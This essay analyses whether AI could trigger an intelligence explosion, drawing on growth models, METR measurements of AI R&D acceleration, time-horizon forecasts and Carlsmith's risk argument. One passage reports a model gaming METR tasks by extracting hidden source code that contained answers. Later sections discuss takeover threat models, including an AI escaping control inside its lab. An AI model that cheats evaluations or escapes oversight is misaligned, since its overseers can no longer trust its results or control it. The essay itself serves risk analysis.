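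Ord also considers the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. If each generation takes at least three months, there are at most four a year, and capability stays finite however large each gain is. If the first generation takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into six months. A blow-up therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. Training runs can currently take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Developers can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but nobody knows how far that approach can go.

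### Estimating δ from returns to research

Economists usually start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little compute it needs to reach a given level of ability, and let R be research effort. Leaving out a constant,

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive if ideas get harder to find. With a fixed research effort, δ is −β, and growth gradually slows.

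AI changes this by adding to research effort. Suppose that each 1 percent rise in A raises R by e percent. Then R grows as A^e, and

δ = λe − β = β(re − 1), where r = λ/β

The ratio r measures the returns to research effort, and the product re measures the strength of the feedback loop. Growth accelerates by itself only if re is above 1. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, e is 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. Growth then accelerates by itself only if r is above 1.

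We can estimate r from history. The growth rate of A is R^λ · A^(−β), which stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. During a period of steady progress, then,

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

Progress could accelerate even if ideas are getting harder to find, as computer chips illustrate. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density doubled about 20 times over that period, so r, the number of density doublings for each doubling of researchers, is 20 · ln 2/ln 18, or nearly 5. Progress on chips would slow with a fixed number of researchers, but an automated workforce that grew in step with the chips could speed it up.

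For AI software, the estimates fall on both sides of 1. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several measurements of how fast efficiency has grown. They also cite evidence that staff numbers at leading labs have doubled or tripled each year and that the supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Dividing the growth rates gives these values of r:

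| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers | r if research effort doubles yearly | r if it triples yearly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | Main training phase, small models | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Main training phase, largest models | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Main training phase | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All of training | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All of training | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Chan and colleagues use Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of r, which run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster than today within about a year and a half. In the growth equation, the pace reaches ten times its starting value when nine-tenths of the time to the blow-up has passed, so the blow-up would come about two months later.

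Even an exact value of r would not give a date, because δ = λ(1 − 1/r) also depends on λ, which measures how much researchers get in each other's way.

| r | δ if λ = 1 | Blow-up at c = 0.5 | δ if λ = 0.5 | Blow-up at c = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | never | −0.06 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 12 years | 0.08 | 24 years |
| 1.9 | 0.47 | 4.2 years | 0.24 | 8.4 years |

### How strong the loop is before full automation

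People still do part of the research, so e is below 1 and the loop is weaker than r suggests. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated its present strength. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that the score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. If better software has the same effect as more compute, and r is about 1, then acceleration sustains itself when each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

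They then compared this with experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Taken at face value, their reports imply a productivity gain of (ln 4)/16, or about 9 percent per point, and a loop strength of 0.56. For the strength to reach 1, those 16 points would have had to make research nearly 12 times as productive.

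Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from an eightfold rise in code output that AI coding agents at least double what an Anthropic researcher gets done, but some colleagues disagree. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would put the loop at 0.28. But if software efficiency grows tenfold a year and research effort threefold, r is 2.1 and the fourfold gain puts the loop at about 1.2, above the threshold. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

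The strength of the loop also changes as AI takes over more of the work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI did 1 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August. So even if the loop is too weak on average over two years, it could be stronger now.

### Whether experiments become the bottleneck

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who studied returns to research at Epoch AI, have argued that this makes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone less likely. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has defended the possibility. They disagree mainly about how well thinking can replace experiments.

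Suppose research effort depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments, and that only labour grows. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort if labour grows 10-fold | 100-fold | Million-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 |

Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level at a running cost similar to that of today's systems, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. But if the elasticity is 0.5, having a million times as many researchers could at most double the research effort.

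Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but remains possible if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. More research might also help them extrapolate better from small experiments, which could loosen the bottleneck.

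Tasks that AI can't speed up have a similar effect. If two parts of training each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency only about doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. During the spurt, the growth rate can rise just as it would with a positive δ, but then the spurt ends.

Better AI brings in revenue that can buy more chips, which would relieve the compute bottleneck. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson and three economists show how such feedback loops combine. In Cunningham and colleagues' restatement, the strengths of the loops must add up to at least 1, so a software loop of 0.56 would need at least another 0.44 from revenue spent on chips and data. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add that abundant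 AI could speed up technology and production outside the AI industry. These loops depend on factories and power stations, so they could pass the threshold and still take years to have much effect.

### Thorstad's objections and Nordhaus's tests

Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion need much more support than their defenders have given. Ideas get harder to find, any step that is hard to improve can slow the rest, and chips and energy face physical limits. Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, such as in chess ratings.

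The first two objections correspond to β and to the bottlenecks above. Both lower δ, but the estimates so far don't show whether they push it below zero. Physical limits determine where growth stops, which could be far above human ability. The chess example depends on the scale used to measure skill. Every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so if the rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially. The same process can have a δ of 0 on one scale and −1 on another, so we can't interpret an estimate of δ without knowing how its author measured capability. But Thorstad is right that a short acceleration isn't enough. The argument requires growth to continue until AI is far more capable than people, and most of the evidence covers a few years of progress below that level.

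In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics. He reasoned that if computers could easily replace other inputs, productivity growth should speed up and capital's share of income should rise towards 100 percent. Most of his tests gave no sign that a singularity was near. More recent evidence on the economy as a whole also gives little sign of one. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

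These readings count against an economic explosion already under way, but we can learn little from them about acceleration inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could accelerate for some time before Nordhaus's statistics changed.

### Progress at Anthropic since October 2025

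The most direct measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

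METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning about causes.

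A doubled pace doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. Let G be the growth rate of overall capability, measured as training compute times software efficiency. Part of it comes from outside inputs such as new staff and chips, and the loop adds re times G. So

G = outside part + re · G, which gives G = outside part/(1 − re)

A loop of strength 0.5 therefore eventually doubles the rate of progress, which then stays at that level as long as outside inputs keep growing at the same pace. If AI caused all of the acceleration, METR's confidence interval would correspond to loop strengths of 0.33 to 0.64. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.56 implies progress 2.3 times as fast as it would be without feedback. So their finding that the loop is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration is compatible with METR's finding that the rate of progress has doubled.

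METR's figure is also compatible with a stronger loop that is still speeding up. Progress could have averaged 1.9 times the old pace over the year because it jumped once at the start, or because it kept accelerating throughout. If the whole rise came from a constant positive δ, starting from the old pace, progress would now be 4.3 times as fast as before, and the equation's solution would become infinite in less than four months. This doesn't fit METR's estimate of the current pace, since METR would be surprised if it were far above 3 times the old one. A jump followed by a slower climb fits much better, but it doesn't determine the sign of δ.

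dprkay (2026), in the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the published scores fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump with no lasting change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Earlier accelerations had other causes. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of capability sped up around the time developers began training models to reason at length. A new training method of that kind raises c but is not evidence about δ.

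Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a more alarming conclusion from METR's figure. If software and compute used to contribute equally to progress, and compute grows as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If experiments matter as much as labour, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because ideas have become harder to find, which is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

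However, the size of the labour gain doesn't show that the acceleration will compound. In Cotra's account, AI has to keep adding more labour just to hold the new pace, because ideas keep getting harder to find. It will add enough to raise the pace again only if re is above 1, and we can't tell whether it is from the twelvefold figure unless we know how many capability points produced that gain.

Anthropic's safety policy also defines its threshold by the rate of progress. The threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the early warning threshold in July, although METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.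 A company can cross such a threshold whether δ is above, at or below zero.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first and largest phase of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

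This is a striking change, but the steep part covers less than a year at a single company. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong post, offers an explanation that does not involve feedback from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and a model released around March 2026 combined two years of research. The company could then quickly use the larger stock of chips it had built up. On this account, the fast decline comes partly from working through a backlog, and it should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

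Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and pointed out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later phase in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two broader capability indices show no matching break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

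Neither the Anthropic nor the OpenAI figures are enough to determine δ. Both show a faster rate, but δ measures how the rate responds to capability when outside inputs stay the same, and both companies were also changing their staff, chips and training methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest experiments that would separate these effects, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, with AI labour as a cheaper substitute for people. A lab could also give some teams this year's model and others last year's, with the same chips, and compare how much each group improves the software. That would measure e for one step in capability. Estimating r would still require figures that labs don't publish, especially how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

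## Capability forecasts and how they date a longer argument

Most of the arguments so far describe a possible harm, or what would make it more likely, without giving a date. Forecasts of AI capability give dates for abilities, such as completing a month of programming work unaided, but do not predict whether anyone will be harmed. People who want to date a catastrophe usually take the date from one of these forecasts, so its errors carry over to their estimates.

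### How METR measures a time horizon

Many recent forecasts rely on the time horizon, a measure METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025). A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The model is usually several times faster than the person.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays experts to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. The model tries each task about six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. We can write the curve as

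P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, H is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes 16-hour tasks half the time and 3-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. Then b is 0.83, and the curve implies 95 percent success only on tasks of up to 27 minutes, and 99 percent on tasks of under 4 minutes. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons, partly because a few broken tasks could distort them.

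The horizon also doesn't show how much a model's success varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them, so METR compares a 2-hour task to what a new hire, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in 2 hours.

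### Doubling times and recent readings

METR first estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then got faster. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, gives a doubling time of a little over four months since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that revision, puts growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecasts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute.

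The tasks used to measure time horizons are now too easy to measure the latest models reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that its new suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. In May it added a measurement for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

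Specification gaming also complicates measurement. When METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where success takes judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

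### One extrapolation under two doubling times

If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows from H₀ to H in

D · log₂(H/H₀) months

The calculation starts from Opus 4.6's 12 hours at the beginning of February 2026, with a month of work taken as 167 hours and a year as 2,000.

| Horizon | Doublings needed | If D = 7 months | If D = 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A month of work | 3.8 | April 2028 | May 2027 |
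| A year of work | 7.4 | May 2030 | July 2028 |

The dates for a month of work are almost a year apart, and those for a year of work nearly two years apart, because any error in D applies to every remaining doubling. An error in the starting horizon shifts all later dates by the same amount. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and each date in the last column is 15 months later starting from 5.3 hours than from 66.

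The doubling time seems the more reliable of the two inputs. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress if D is four months.

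A steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model family that improved steadily would seem to speed up as its horizon crossed the 2-to-30-minute range, and to slow down afterwards.

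Forecast dates also depend on the kind of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimates that the 50 percent horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. With D at four months, AI would reach year-long tasks that are easy and cheap to check about two years before year-long tasks picked at random inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap at 80 percent reliability, where horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times those Google reports. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. If so, shifting the whole curve by 20 months would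 not fully correct for it.

### From a trend to a range of dates

An extrapolation gives a single date, but forecasters are usually unsure of every number in it. The AI Futures Project's timelines model accounts for this uncertainty by running many simulations. Each run draws the uncertain inputs from ranges the forecasters chose and produces one arrival date. If 30 percent of the runs produce a date by 2028, the model's probability of arrival by then is 30 percent.

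The original version of the current model used the time horizon to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive, which the group defines as the point when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A forecaster chose the horizon's present doubling time and the horizon an Automated Coder would need. The model converted that required horizon into a level of effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better software, and projected when effective compute would reach it. The projection included growth in chips and staff and feedback from AI research.

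The forecaster also has to choose the shape of the trend. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The timelines forecast behind it gave substantial weight to a super-exponential curve, on which each doubling of task length takes 10 percent less time than the last. The group reasoned that longer tasks may need few extra skills, so going from week-long to year-long tasks could be easier than going from hour-long to week-long ones.

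This assumption has a large effect on the date. If the first doubling takes D months, all the later ones together take a finite time:

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D

If the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting length. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would reach a year of work in 22 months, compared with 30 on a plain exponential, where every doubling takes four months. Starting from 12 minutes instead would add 24 months on the plain exponential but only about 8 on the super-exponential curve. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed 10 percent, and the first version of the model used that figure in every super-exponential run, without allowing for uncertainty.

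The historical data give this shape little support. METR found that an exponential fitted horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a finite date. The trend could still bend later. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt accepted that a bend could be made roughly consistent with past data, but said that one producing full automation of research engineering by the end of 2026 would need somewhat overfitted numbers.

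In August 2026 the AI Futures Project called the time-horizon method hugely flawed. People disagree strongly about the shape of the curve, and it isn't clear which horizon, if any, amounts to an Automated Coder. The group added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. It prefers uplift and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that the level needed was 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

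| Uplift now | Doubling time of the excess | Wait for an uplift of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 21 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months |
| 4 (average in a survey of Anthropic staff) | 5 months | 13 months |
| 1.04 (roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound) | 5 months | 44 months |

The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is only a weak check, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, which also share a projection of effective compute. The group acknowledges that its forecasters may have unknowingly favoured their existing views.

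### How the forecasts moved in 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. Both forecasters had shortened their median estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, had also lowered the 80 percent horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With four-month doublings on a plain exponential, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by six months, about a third of the total shift. Kokotajlo lowered it because he changed his judgement of what the milestone requires, which no measurement of progress could have confirmed.

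The August update moved the forecast dates slightly earlier. Then METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. This is an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50 percent chance before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

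Lifland and colleagues estimate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the simulation runs that matched the 1.7 estimate, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, while their simpler extrapolations mostly ran from July 2027 to mid-2028. Adding an estimate that the speed-up was only 1.2 in May made the filtered model's dates later. They have not settled why their model was wrong. The biggest influence on their new dates was METR's report, and the METR researchers who wrote it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3.

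These dates are also conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-imposed slowdown in 2027 would not make the forecast wrong.

### How dated forecasts have turned out

Forecasters can check claims that give a date, and the dates have passed for many claims made in the past two years. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of them with what happened.

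| Who forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Todd, from August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Most forecasters | An 80 percent time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open maths problem around 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
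| *AI 2027* | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| Todd and most forecasters | No large effects on GDP or employment yet | None so far |

Most of the errors came from expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress the most. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by September 2025 at the latest, which Greenblatt believes did not happen.

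A scenario with many dated details can also be scored on its pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, so an event the scenario placed 12 months after its start would take about 18. By August the group's estimate was 70 to 90 percent. In November the group concluded that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. A scenario can therefore be too slow on the measure that matters most for what happens next, even if it is too fast on most others.

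Anthropic's best-known prediction is still open. In March 2025 the company told the US government it expected that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt made this testable in late 2025 by specifying that powerful AI should be able to automate AI research almost completely, do the remote part of scientific research at most companies, and do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction is false. Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6 percent, mainly because it would require progress far above existing trends.

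The evidence since then is mixed. METR (2026) thought, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its own employees. But models reached an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours eight months earlier than the end of 2026, the date given by extrapolating the trend Greenblatt relied on. Greenblatt also sketched a schedule consistent with Anthropic's prediction. On that schedule, AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as productive by March 2026, almost three times by June and five times by September. Anthropic staff surveyed in April reported an average fourfold gain, ahead of the schedule, although they probably overestimated it.

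Failure of the prediction would be only weak evidence about whose view of AI progress was better. Greenblatt supposes that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50 percent. Failure would then have a 94 percent chance on Greenblatt's view and a 50 percent chance on Anthropic's, a ratio of less than two to one. Success would be about eight times as likely on Anthropic's view as on Greenblatt's. A yes-or-no score also ignores the size of the miss. If powerful AI arrived in October 2027, Anthropic's date would be wrong by months, while a forecaster's median of 2035 would be wrong by years.

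### Where the date enters Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith (2021) uses a capability forecast as part of a longer argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Thorstad notes that each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities can be multiplied.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
| --- | --- |
| It becomes feasible to build powerful AI agents by 2070 | 65% |
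| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until all humanity is disempowered | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives 5.1 percent. Only the first premise forecasts when the technology will arrive. The others are about what people and AI systems would do once it is feasible, and METR's measurements have little direct bearing on them.

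Someone who trusts the recent forecasts might raise the probability of the first premise to 95 percent. If the other premises stay fixed, the overall estimate rises to 7.5 percent, and even certainty about the first premise would raise it only to 7.9 percent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, which is higher than a change to the first premise alone could have produced from the original numbers.

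The other premises may not stay fixed, however. If powerful AI arrives in 2028 instead of 2060, researchers have three fewer decades to work out how to align it. If this raises the probability of the third premise from 40 to 60 percent, the total becomes 11.3 percent, and the indirect effect of early arrival is larger than the direct one. The 2070 deadline also applies to the later steps. An AI that arrives in 2028 has 42 years to disempower humanity before the deadline, compared with two years for one that arrives in 2068, so early arrival may also raise the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises.

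The probability of the third premise could also fall. Recent forecasts are about language models, and Thorstad argues that these understand moral instructions well enough to make gross misreadings of their goals less likely. Someone who accepted that might raise the first premise to 95 percent and lower the third to 30 percent, which would give an overall probability of 5.6 percent, barely above Carlsmith's original estimate.

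### From "capable by" to "harm by"

To use a forecast of when AI will gain an ability to predict when it will cause harm, we also need to know how capable it must be to be dangerous, how long adoption takes, and the hazard rate, which is the chance of harm per unit of time.

The threshold for danger may not match any milestone that forecasters use. The definition of an Automated Coder, for example, depends on which workers a company would rather keep, not on what harm the AI could do. The threshold also depends on reliability. Suppose a takeover plan has ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. An AI that completes each step half the time will complete the plan about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent per step it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 90 percent of the time. On the curve fitted earlier, the 99 percent horizon is about 257 times shorter than the 50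 percent horizon. If the curve keeps its shape and D is four months, an AI would reach 99 percent success on 16-hour steps 32 months after it first reached 50 percent. The threshold is much lower for a harm that an AI can attempt many times with little effort, such as breaking into poorly protected computers.

The adoption lag, the time between an ability existing and people using it where it could do harm, depends on the argument. Gradual disempowerment requires AI to take over work across the economy, and Todd reports that AI assisted with only 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025. For an AI that escapes control inside the company that built it, the lag could be close to zero. Anthropic was using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. Outsiders may therefore measure a model's abilities only after the danger has begun.

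The hazard rate applies only once dangerous systems are in use. If an AI past the threshold arrives in year a, the lag is L years and the hazard is a constant λ, the chance of harm by year T is

1 − exp(−λ(T − a − L))

as long as T is later than a + L. To allow for uncertainty about arrival, we average this over the possible values of a. Suppose arrival is equally likely at the start of 2028 and the start of 2036, and we want the chance of harm by the end of 2040.

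| Case | Lag | Hazard per year | Chance of harm by the end of 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case | 2 years | 2% | 12.8% |
| Both arrival dates a year earlier | 2 years | 2% | 14.5% |
| Slower adoption | 5 years | 2% | 7.4% |
| Lower hazard | 2 years | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Bringing both arrival dates forward by a year adds less than two percentage points to the risk, while lowering the hazard by a factor of ten removes almost nine-tenths of it. Forecasters have several ways to estimate the arrival dates, and their estimates differ by a few years. Expert estimates of the hazard differ by well over a factor of ten.

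The arrival date matters more if the hazard rises over time, as it would if AI kept improving after crossing the threshold. If the hazard starts at zero when systems come into use and rises by half a percentage point a year, the starting case gives a 14.2 percent chance of harm. Moving both arrival dates a year earlier raises that chance to 17.1 percent.

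## How evidence bears on arguments that give no date

A forecast that AI will do something by September is wrong if AI hasn't done it by October. Arguments that give only a direction or an endpoint can't be refuted this way, and some critics think that is enough reason to dismiss them. Much of the dispute concerns *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, but don't say when. A page on the book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, compares their position to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but couldn't have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

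### Whether an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path

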